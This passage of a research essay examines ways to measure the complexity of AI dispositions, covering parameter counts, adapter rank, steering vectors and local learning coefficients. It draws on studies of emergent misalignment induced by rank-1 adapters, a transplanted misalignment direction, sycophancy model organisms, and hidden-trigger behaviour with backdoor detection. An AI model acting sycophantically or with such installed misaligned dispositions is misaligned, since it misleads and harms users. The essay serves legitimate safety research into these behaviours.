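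Aghajanyan and colleagues observed the effect within a single model. They pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks at successive checkpoints. The dimension fell steadily, although the tasks never changed and pretraining did not use their data. At every checkpoint, however, easier tasks such as judging whether a review is positive had lower dimensions than ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of logical inference. That ordering might reflect the complexity of the tasks, or ordinary text might simply prepare a model better for some of them.

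A low count of changed parameters therefore can't show that a disposition is simple in itself, as the claim about compact intent requires. Kane and colleagues' pairs show how much the starting model matters. The organism and its control both came from Qwen3-8B and used the same sycophancy examples. Changing 5% of the parameters still brought out nearly the full behavior in only one of them.

A fairer comparison of two dispositions would use a base model that has neither, but it is difficult to confirm that a model lacks them. The ordinary attacks could not distinguish the organisms from their controls. Limited-parameter fine-tuning could, but its evidence that a disposition is absent is slow learning, which is also what the comparison is supposed to measure. With a model organism, the experimenters at least know what they put in and left out.

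### Parameters and bits

In principle, a single trained parameter can hold a whole corpus, because a real number has unlimited digits. Someone could write the text as digits after a decimal point and build a network that reads them out. Actual weights have limited precision. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so a single trained number can select among at most 65,536 versions of the model. In general, d numbers at b bits each can select among at most 2^(d × b) versions, and sending them takes d × b bits.

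Li and colleagues measure description length in degrees of freedom instead of bits, and note that the two differ only by a constant factor if every number has the same precision. Precision varies across the results above, so each total here is based on an assumed storage format and excludes the seeds and the code.

| Update | Trained numbers | Bits per number | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 199,210-weight network | 750 | 32 | 24,000 |
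| MRPC, RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 32 | 6,624 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 16 | 208 |
| 5% of a rank-32 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model | about 4 million | 16 | about 65 million |

The choice of precision can change which update is best. When Morris and colleagues limited the update to under a kilobyte, 32-bit numbers worked better than 16-bit ones even though only half as many fit. An update's size can also overstate the information it contains, since the last few bits of each number may not matter. Rounding the numbers until the score drops would give a tighter figure, but the measure would then also depend on tolerance to damage.

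Bob also needs to know which parameters to change. If Alice picks them at random, she can send the seed of the random number generator, perhaps 64 bits, and he can reproduce her choice. If she picks them by looking at the data, she has to send their positions. Sending the positions of 1,000 parameters out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits, more than the 16,000 bits for their values at 16 bits each.

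A well-chosen set of parameters can be smaller yet take longer to describe, because the description must also record their positions. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, small networks that kept only their largest weights, with some further training, often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than training in a random subspace required, but those counts leave out the positions of the kept weights.

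*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) gives a more extreme case. It first fine-tunes a model, then uses that run to compute a small set of directions for a second round of training. BERT, an earlier language model, scored 84.31 on MRPC with 32 trained numbers and 75.05 with 8. In random subspaces, Aghajanyan and colleagues needed 1,037 and 1,608 numbers for two sizes of BERT to reach their 90% threshold. But Bob can't generate the computed directions from a seed, because they come from an earlier fine-tuning run. He would need either the directions themselves, which are far longer than the 32 numbers, or the data to repeat the run. TinyLoRA avoids this problem because its directions come from the base model's weights, which Bob already has, and from random matrices that he can generate from a seed.

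## What does the rank of the fine-tuning update tell us?

A fine-tuning update can also be small in the sense that it changes each weight matrix in only a few directions. The number of independent directions is the rank of the update. A weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns turns an input x into an output W₀x. A low-rank adapter adds a correction:

W₀x + s · B(Ax),

where A has r rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. The change in the weights is sBA, which has rank r at most. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter computes one number, a·x, and adds that multiple of b to the output. A disposition that such an adapter can produce sounds very simple.

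### Imposed rank and effective rank

One way to get a rank is to impose it, by training adapters of rank 1, 2, 4 and so on and taking the smallest rank that reaches the target. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the smallest r for which some rank-r adapter brings the loss within a tolerance of what full fine-tuning achieves. In its comparison, the language model LLaMA-7B nearly matched full fine-tuning at rank 4 to 8, while the robot-control model π0 needed a rank of about 128. As with intrinsic dimension, a measured value is only an upper bound on this minimum.

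The other way is to fine-tune with no limit on rank and examine the resulting change, ΔW. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with a strength σ (its singular value), sorted from strongest to weakest. The share of the total "energy" in the top k pieces is

E(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (sum of all σᵢ²).

The effective rank is the smallest k at which E(k) reaches a chosen level. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, the top piece holds 91% of the energy and the top two hold 99%. The update therefore has an effective rank of 1 at the 90% level and 2 at the 99% level, although its literal rank is 3. Keeping only the top k pieces leaves a relative error of √(1 − E(k)), so even the 99% level allows an error of up to 10%.

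When the update comes from an adapter, *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) computes the singular values of the scaled product sBA, not of A or B separately. This makes sense because doubling B and halving A changes both matrices but leaves the update the same.

The literal rank of an unrestricted update is a nearly useless measure of simplicity. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, yet the update matrices had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A sparse update can have full rank. For example, changing only the 2,048 diagonal entries of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix affects 0.05% of its weights, but the change has rank 2,048. A rank-1 update, by contrast,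 usually changes every weight.

### Why the two ranks disagree

Nothing in particular pushes full fine-tuning to use few directions. Many different updates may produce the same behavior, and the effective rank describes only the one that training found. Imposing a low rank instead tests whether any update of that rank works. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of π0, reaching 99% of the update's energy took between 0.2 and 0.9 of the full rank, depending on the part of the network and the data. For a matrix of width 1,024, that is roughly 200 to 920 directions, yet adapters of rank 128 came close to the performance of full fine-tuning.

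*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found a similar gap for language models trained further on code. The updates from full training had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters, and the rank grew with more data. *Behemoth* (2026), which edits single facts in small models, found effective ranks under 40 out of a possible 256 but concluded that these were "not a helpful guide" to choosing an adapter's rank.

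Energy also measures the size of a piece, which may differ from its effect on behavior. A better check is to keep some of the pieces, delete the rest and run the model. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for one group of modules in a robot-control model, π0.5. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model scored 68.3% without the update to these modules and 88.2% with it. With only the top four directions of each matrix's update, it scored 86.4%. With every direction except those four, it scored 55.8%, well below its score without the update. The updates of a second model contained high-rank noise from low-precision training, but the top directions still accounted for most of the gain.

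For reasoning in language models, a single direction in each matrix's update can be enough. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update after full reinforcement learning and scaled it up to the size of the whole update. This recovered 99.17% of the trained models' performance on average. They describe the result as over 99% of the gains, but their measure is a ratio of accuracies. If a base model scores 60% and the trained model 80%, a version that scores 79.2% has 99% of the accuracy but 96% of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation needed many more directions, so effective rank depends on the training method as well as on what the model learned.

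### One direction is not a short description

A rank-r adapter trains r(m + n) numbers for each matrix, but some of them are redundant. At rank 1, doubling b and halving a leaves the update unchanged, so one number is superfluous. In general, one can insert any invertible r by r matrix between B and A and its inverse next to it, which makes r² numbers redundant. This leaves

r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r)

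degrees of freedom, a count that *ScaLoRA* (2025) also uses. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, with 16 bits per number:

| Rank | Degrees of freedom | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,095 | 65,520 |
| 8 | 32,704 | 523,264 |
| 64 | 258,048 | about 4.1 million |
| 2,048 (full) | 4,194,304 | about 67 million |

A rank-1 update therefore takes about a thousandth as many bits to describe as an unrestricted one, but that is still about 65,500 bits, most of which specify which direction to use. This description is over 300 times as long as the 208 bits of the 13-number update that raised a model's mathematics scores, and far longer than the 17-word prompt that made a model yield more often.

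They are unnecessary if Bob can generate the direction from a seed. With a 64-bit seed for a and b and a 16-bit trained strength, the update still has rank 1 but takes only 80 bits. One trained number can also produce a full-rank update by multiplying a fixed random matrix of full rank, as in a random subspace of dimension one. *RandLoRA* (2025) relies on the same idea to make full-rank updates with relatively few trained parameters. For a given matrix and precision, a low rank therefore limits how long the description needs to be, but a high rank doesn't imply that it must be long.

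### What low-rank adapters have produced

The most relevant result for dispositions is that a single rank-1 adapter can induce emergent misalignment, the wider misbehavior that training on insecure code or other narrowly harmful examples can cause. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported this result and also produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In its improved model organisms, 99% of replies were coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the rank-1 effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using risky financial advice.

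A behavior that appears at rank 1 may not appear at higher ranks. A less restricted update can always copy the rank-1 solution, but training may not produce that solution. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. With low-rank adapters, 3.4% of the replies were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Low-rank training moved the model's activations toward a direction associated with misaligned replies, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in over 20% of replies.

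Drake and Eberstadt suggest that an adapter with too little capacity to learn the insecure code more directly uses general misalignment as a shortcut, and that full fine-tuning doesn't need the shortcut. They studied one model family, and some of their results come from single runs. If they are right, the smallest sufficient rank for a disposition may be 1 even though full-rank training on the same data doesn't produce it.

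*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) provides evidence on capabilities from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Rank-1 adapters raised the model's score from 23.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, where full fine-tuning reached 60.0%. The score rose from 83.4% to 91.0% on MATH500, where full fine-tuning reached 92.2%, and from 49.0% to 58.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where full fine-tuning reached 59.1%. The adapters therefore recovered between 73% and 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

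The "rank-1" update has one direction in each of 448 matrices. It trains just under 0.03% of 32 billion parameters, or up to 9.6 million numbers, which take about 154 million bits to store at 16 bits each. The training data contained roughly 10 million tokens. If the base model could encode them at one bit per token, a program that stored the data and repeated the training would be about fifteen times shorter than one that stored the update.

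Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, 2026) used adapters to measure how the style of the training solutions affects intrinsic dimension. For each of 14 styles, they trained Gemma-3 4B on the same school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and recorded the smallest number of adapter parameters that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems. The table shows five of the styles.

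| Style of solution | Adapter parameters needed | Test accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Short program, run by an interpreter | 1.49 million | 62.8% |
| Free-form reasoning from a larger Gemma model | 2.05 million | 67.5% |
| One or two sentences of reasoning | 3.92 million | 59.0% |
| Very short, equation-style reasoning | 533 million | 44.6% |
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 14.9% |

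The last count exceeds the size of the model because a full-rank adapter trains about twice as many numbers as a square matrix contains. Prasad and colleagues varied the rank and the number of adapted matrices together, so these parameter counts can't be converted into a minimum rank.

The problems and the base model are the same in every row, but the count varies by a factor of about 3,500. Across all 14 styles, lower counts went with higher accuracy on the test problems and on harder variants (rank correlation 0.93). Making half of the solutions incorrect raised the count for free-form reasoning from 2.05 million to 257 million. Likewise, training a model to be sycophantic on bare capitulations ("You're right, it's C") might need a very different update from training it on replies that explain why the user's answer seems convincing, even if the model learns to yield equally often from both.

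### Steering vectors

A rank-1 adapter adds a·x times b to a layer's output, so the strength of the change depends on the input. Replacing a·x with a constant makes the layer add the same vector for every input. This is a steering vector, the limiting case of a low-rank update. It doesn't change the weight matrix, and it takes about half as many numbers to specify as a rank-1 change to a square matrix.

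Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that some adapters of much higher rank behave almost like steering vectors. In one task, they trained a rank-64 adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B to make the model always choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one, without labeling the options as risky or safe. They then tested whether the model could identify its own attitude to risk. They also recorded what the adapter added to the layer's output at 40 word positions, half of them in an unrelated passage. Nearly all of the 40 added vectors lay along the same line, so on these inputs the adapter used essentially one direction, although its rank allowed 64. A singular value decomposition of the weights alone could miss this, because it doesn't account for which inputs occur.

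Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, and these worked at least as well as the adapters on the tasks without a hidden trigger. For one task, vectors from different random seeds had little in common, so a disposition may have many sufficient directions rather than a single one.

A constant vector can even produce conditional behavior. In another task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger was present. Wang and colleagues added a vector at the last position of every prompt, and the model achieved nearly perfect accuracy on new examples, although neither the vector nor the adapter made it report the trigger reliably. They have preliminary evidence that the vector, which doesn't itself contain the condition, works by changing what the model's attention picks up from the earlier text, where the trigger is either present or absent.

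Steering vectors can also improve capabilities. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that they improved mathematics performance about as much as full reinforcement learning did for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and that low-rank adapters closed most of the remaining gaps.

### Layers, scaling and norm

"Rank 1" describes both Turner and colleagues' single adapter and Ward and colleagues' 448 adapters, so a rank means little without the number of adapted matrices. Rank also trades off against that number. In *Behemoth*, editing a fact generally required changing several blocks of the network at rank 32, but one block was enough at rank 64 or higher.

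The scaling factor s also matters. A common convention sets s = α/r, where the experimenter chooses α. Rao and colleagues used α = 256 for their rank-1 adapter and α = 64 for a rank-32 comparison, so this convention multiplies the first update by 256 and the second by 2 (or about 11 under a variant that divides by √r). The rank-32 run also used half the learning rate and adapted many more matrices. A difference between the two runs therefore couldn't be attributed to rank alone.

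These settings largely control how far the weights move. The usual measure is the norm of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that the norm of an update's best rank-k approximation grows with k and never exceeds the norm of the full update. With singular values of 10, 3 and 1, the norm is 10 at rank 1, 10.44 at rank 2 and 10.49 at rank 3. The difference is much larger when the squared norm is spread over hundreds of directions. A low-rank adapter may then fail because its update is too small, even though a larger update in the same direction would have worked.

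Cai and colleagues remove this difference by enlarging the strongest piece, and *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses the same correction. When Cai and colleagues varied the size of the piece, performance rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 times the norm of the full update. Their supervised updates had norms 10 to 100 times those from reinforcement learning, so comparing the two methods by rank alone would hide a large difference in how much the model changed. However, Drake and Eberstadt also ran full fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the starting weights, and concluded that the update's structure, rather than its norm, explained why the insecure code did not cause broad misalignment.

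Experimenters who report a rank for a disposition should therefore also report the norm of the update and list the matrices they adapted. They should tune the learning rate separately at each rank, as with small parameter counts.

### What the base model supplies

A rank-1 update to one matrix can detect one pattern and add one vector. Anything more complicated, such as choosing which harmful advice to give and writing it fluently, has to come from the rest of the network. The update may just activate machinery that pretraining already built. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the base model already represents the relevant concept, that later layers already use it, and that training finds a direction that leads to it. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* starts from a similar working assumption, so its results are consistent with that view but don't establish it.

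Drake and Eberstadt provide more direct evidence. They extracted a misalignment direction from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned replies 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but the second model had not been trained on the harmful examples, so it must already have had some of what it needed to respond to the direction.

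Model size also matters. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, fine-tuning on 29 reasoning examples greatly improved the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out examples fell. A rank-1 adapter also produced substantial gains in the 32-billion-parameter version. The larger model probably already had most of the ability.

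Low rank alone doesn't prove this, especially when the adapters cover the whole network. One experiment found that an adapter could memorize 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, Ward and colleagues' adapters could store about 19 million bits, which leaves plenty of room for new information. They also tried using individual directions from their adapters as steering vectors, but the results were inconclusive.

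Turner and colleagues' result shows that one direction in a suitable model can be enough to produce broad misalignment. This doesn't establish that harmful intent is compact, because the same direction would presumably do nothing useful in a network with random weights, and it might do much less in a model that had never learned to write as a malicious character. To find out how much the base model contributes, an experimenter could repeat Aghajanyan and colleagues' comparison of pretraining checkpoints, using adapters of a fixed rank and norm, and find the first checkpoint at which the adapters can produce the disposition.

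## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The rank of an update counts the directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the finished model's weights can move without making it worse. If they can move freely in most directions, a description can be short because it doesn't need to specify the weights precisely. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior, as they do in neural networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to individual trained networks.

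### Volume and tolerance

Suppose a network's trained weights w* are at a local minimum of the loss, and draw a small box around them. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the box whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. If Alice and Bob both know the box, the number of bits she needs to direct him to this region is

−log₂(V(ε) ÷ volume of the box).

For small ε, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε,

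V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. Halving the tolerance therefore takes about λ more bits. (In some cases the formula has an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly.)

Three examples with two weights, each between −1 and 1, show how λ can differ between networks of the same size.

If the extra loss is w₁² + w₂², the good weights form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.

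If the extra loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect. The good weights form a strip of width 2√ε across the whole box, so λ = 1/2.

If the extra loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the good weights form a cross. Its wider arm contains every point with w₂ between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The cross has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/4.

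At ε = 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, the bits come out as follows.

| Extra loss | λ | Leading term, λ log₂(1/ε) | Exact number of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 8 | 8.35 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 2 | 1.19 |

In a regular model, each of the d parameters has its own effect on the output and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, so λ = d/2. Redundancy among the parameters lowers λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of an extra loss of (u + v)². Changing either weight alone raises the loss, but raising u and lowering v by the same amount has no effect, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

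Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Two ways of writing the same network therefore have the same LLC, while simpler measures based on how sharply the loss curves can differ between them.

The drawback of this stability is that λ leaves out the constant c. If the extra loss is 10,000w₁² instead of w₁², the strip is 100 times narrower. Specifying it at ε = 2⁻⁸ takes 10.6 bits instead of 4, but λ is still 1/2. The LLC is the rate at which the description grows as the tolerance shrinks, so two dispositions with the same LLC could have very different description lengths at any tolerance a researcher would use.

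### The singular description-length theorem

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the learning coefficient to two-part codes, in which Alice sends a model and then the data encoded with it. Let Rₙ be the number of extra bits she needs for n data points because Bob does not already know the true distribution of the data. The theorem states that there is a two-part code for which

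Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is the multiplicity, a whole number that is 1 in the simplest cases. For a regular model with d parameters, the leading term is (d/2) log n. With 1,000 parameters and a million data points, that is about 10,000 bits. A model of the same size with λ = 50 would need only about 1,000.

In this code, Alice and Bob agree on a finite list of distributions that includes one within ε of every distribution the model can produce. They give each distribution on the list a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of weight space that approximately produces it, so a distribution that many weight settings produce has a short codeword. Urdshals and colleagues make ε proportional to 1/n. Sampling noise already puts the best fit to n data points off by about 1/n, so a finer list would use unnecessary bits to describe the model, while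 a coarser one would add too many bits to the description of the data.

The proof requires the data points to be independent draws from one distribution, which some setting of the weights must reproduce exactly. The weights must lie in a bounded region, the loss must be an analytic function of them (a strong form of smoothness), and every possible outcome must have a probability of at least some fixed positive minimum. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. They think it is tolerable for pretraining if each long chunk of text counts as one data point, but add that the framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the usual ways of installing a disposition.

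The λ in the theorem is also a global coefficient, which depends on the whole weight space. The argument for the local coefficient of one trained network is less formal, and is about how coarse a grid of weights can be before the loss rises too much.

The total code length is roughly n times the loss per data point, plus λ log n, so the solution with the shortest code can change as the amount of data grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule "always agree" leaves a loss of 0.50 bits per conversation and has λ = 10, while "agree unless the user is clearly wrong" leaves 0.49 bits and has λ = 100. The cruder rule gives the shorter code until there are about 155,000 conversations. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, where regret (the reward a policy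 misses compared with the best one) replaces the loss. When they trained policies in a small grid world, regret fell in sharp steps and the LLC rose at the same points.

### How the estimator works

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with billions of dimensions, and the local learning coefficient can rarely be derived algebraically. Even for networks with only three layers, exact values are available only in special cases, so *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds.

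Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the LLC by sampling weights near w*. The sampler starts at w*. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data and moves the weights slightly downhill, while a pull of strength γ draws them back toward w* and random noise pushes them around. (The method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD.) After discarding the early steps, the experimenter averages the loss over the remaining ones and computes

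λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at w*).

Here n is the number of data points, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the loss constrains the sampler relative to the noise. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n.

A formula that Ji and colleagues use shows why this counts constrained directions. If the loss rises as ½μu² when the weights move a distance u in some direction, perfect sampling makes that direction add

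½ × nβμ ÷ (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. A steep direction adds almost 1/2 and a flat one adds almost nothing. The pull γ keeps the sampler from wandering off along the flat directions, but it also reduces the contribution of gently sloping ones.

The best check on the accuracy of LLC estimates comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear steps in between. Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients for these networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched them closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and improved accuracy on new images. One would expect this of a measure of simplicity, but the ResNet18 estimates can't be checked directly because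 the network's true LLC is unknown.

### Trouble in large transformers

Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs for Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used nβ = 30, γ = 300 and four sampling runs of 100 or 200 steps each. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor.

Urdshals and colleagues got estimates in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and they list these values among the method's serious problems. Another problem is that the estimate depends on β, which in theory it should not. The recommended β of 1/log n was too small to give stable estimates, so they had to choose another value. They compared only checkpoints of the same model under the same settings, hoping that any bias would affect all of them alike.

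The formulas above suggest that the bias could be large. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction contributes 1/4 only when its curvature μ reaches 10, so the estimate mostly misses directions with lower curvature. At the same nβ, an estimate of 150 means the sampled models' loss averaged 5 nats per token above the trained model's. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of 10.8 nats. The LLC is defined in the limit where the tolerance shrinks to zero, and these samples seem far from that limit.

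Ji and colleagues report the same difficulty with Pythia-1B. Under the standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only that pull.

*From Global to Local* (2025) tested four step sizes on attention heads and warns that plain SGLD can give plausible but inaccurate values when the steps are too large. A variant that adapts its steps to the size of the gradients is safer because it fails with an obvious numerical error. Despite these problems, Urdshals and colleagues argue that their estimates are informative, mainly because the estimates closely track how well the models withstand quantization.

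### Restricting the LLC to chosen data and weights

The standard LLC is measured for a whole model, using its training loss. For a language model, nearly all of that loss concerns grammar, facts and style, and very little concerns agreeing with users who are wrong.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) narrows the local learning coefficient (LLC) in two ways. A data-refined LLC computes the loss on a chosen set of texts instead of the training data. A weight-refined LLC lets only chosen weights vary, so the sampler keeps the rest fixed. An experimenter can apply both restrictions at once.

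Wang and colleagues tried this on a small transformer with two layers of attention heads. In the second layer, heads with low LLCs tended to follow simple rules such as induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. Heads with high LLCs had memorized many common token sequences. Two induction heads had almost equal LLCs on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. Disabling each head in turn showed that this head mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters. These results concern capabilities rather than dispositions. Wang and colleagues also trust the order of their LLC estimates more than the values.

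For sycophancy, the chosen texts could be conversations in which the user is wrong and the reply is sycophantic. The chosen weights could be the few attention heads that Genadi and colleagues found to influence sycophancy, or the low-rank adapter that made the model sycophantic. The adapter is the more attractive choice because the base model stays fixed, so the LLC measures only what fine-tuning added. The LLC also accounts for redundancy among the adapter's numbers. A rank-1 adapter for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 4,096 numbers but only 4,095 degrees of freedom, so its LLC can be at most half of 4,095.

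The problem with this plan is that the definition requires w* to be a local minimum of the loss on the chosen texts. A finished model is unlikely to be at a minimum for sycophantic replies, since a little more training on them would usually lower its loss. Some nearby weights then have a lower loss than w*, so the volume can't be interpreted as intended.

Ji and colleagues avoid this by replacing the loss with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the trained model's predictions to those of the altered model. This divergence is zero at w* and never negative, for any choice of texts. They measured its curvature for all 144 components of Pythia-1B (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) on a task of matching nested brackets, at 154 points in training. When a component became more or less important to the model's predictions, its curvature tended to change too, with a median rank correlation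 of 0.51. But much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. High curvature for one head on sycophancy data would therefore be weak evidence that this head in particular produces the sycophancy.

Because the KL version uses the model's own predictions, it describes how precisely the weights must be set to preserve the whole pattern of yielding and holding firm. By contrast, if a model yields in 80% of conversations and the threshold for having the disposition is 50%, every model with nearly the same weights also meets the threshold. The volume of weights that meet it doesn't shrink at all, so there is no exponent to measure.

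The number of test conversations can then determine the LLC. Ji and colleagues prove that the LLC is half the number of independent directions in which the predictions change, if this number is constant near w*. With 200 conversations and one yes-or-no answer in each, there are at most 200 such directions, so the LLC is at most 100. A network with billions of weights can probably adjust all 200 answers separately. If so, the LLC would be 100 for both the simplest disposition and the most elaborate one. An estimate at a finite tolerance might still distinguish them, since it gives less weight to gentle slopes, but the ranking could then depend on the tolerance.

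### Before and after fine-tuning

A researcher could instead estimate the LLC before and after fine-tuning and subtract. The result is a difference between two exponents, so it does not give the description length of the disposition relative to the base model in bits. At tolerance ε, the difference in length is (λ_after − λ_before) × log₂(1/ε) plus a term that depends on the two constants, which the LLC does not include. The difference in LLC can also be negative if fine-tuning leaves the model in a flatter region.

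Fine-tuning also changes more than the disposition. In most of the Pythia models, the estimated LLC rose smoothly throughout pretraining, so any additional training could account for some of the difference. A control model like Kane and colleagues', fine-tuned on the same prompts with good replies, would help isolate the disposition. The researcher could compare the two models' LLCs using the same conversations and sampler settings. The gap would have to be larger than the variation between repeated sampling runs, and even then it would support only a ranking of the two models.

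I have found no LLC estimate for a disposition that a language model acquired through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Elliott and colleagues' 2026 results are for reinforcement learning, but their policies only navigate a grid. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same kind of sampling to fine-tuned reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. It uses the samples to estimate susceptibilities, which describe how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data, not the LLC. Since the sampling runs on a fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, an LLC experiment on sycophancy looks feasible, though the estimate might not be accurate.

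### Volumes defined by unchanged outputs

The volume itself may be more useful than its exponent. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that random initial weights would land in a region around a trained network where the outputs hardly change, meaning that their average KL divergence from the trained network's outputs stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. The negative logarithm of this probability is a description length for the network, relative to the distribution of initial weights.

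To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose move from the trained weights in a random direction until the divergence reaches the cutoff, and record the distance r. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction with a 1% larger r contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to this average, so the few directions with the largest r account for almost all the volume. A sample of 100 or 1,000 directions will almost certainly miss them and give a volume that is far too small. To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often, and they identify these directions from gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer already stores. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so they treat a higher estimate as a better one.

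For Pythia 31M, the probability came out at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. Storing all 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes only about 1 billion bits, so the figure is a very loose measure of how much information the model needs.

Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do well on its training images but badly on a separate "poison" set. By the end of training, this classifier had a smaller volume than an ordinary one, and therefore a longer description. The difference appeared on test images outside the poison set, and even on ordinary training images that both networks classified equally well. Earlier in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume, probably because the extra objective slowed its learning.

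In these measurements, the volume shrank with the cutoff at the rate for a purely quadratic loss, with an exponent of n/2 for n weights. Judged by the exponent, the poisoned and ordinary classifiers were about equally complex, and they differed only in the constant, which the LLC leaves out. Scherlis and Belrose suspect they found the quadratic rate because they used KL divergence, or because the initial weights follow a bell-shaped distribution, which limits how far a flat direction can extend.

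They speculate that one could compute the divergence on a narrow set of inputs, such as math problems, to learn how difficult those problems are for the model. They also hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and other hidden behavior. For sycophancy, the inputs would be conversations in which the user is mistaken, and the divergence could cover only the choice between yielding and holding firm, so that changes in wording would not count.

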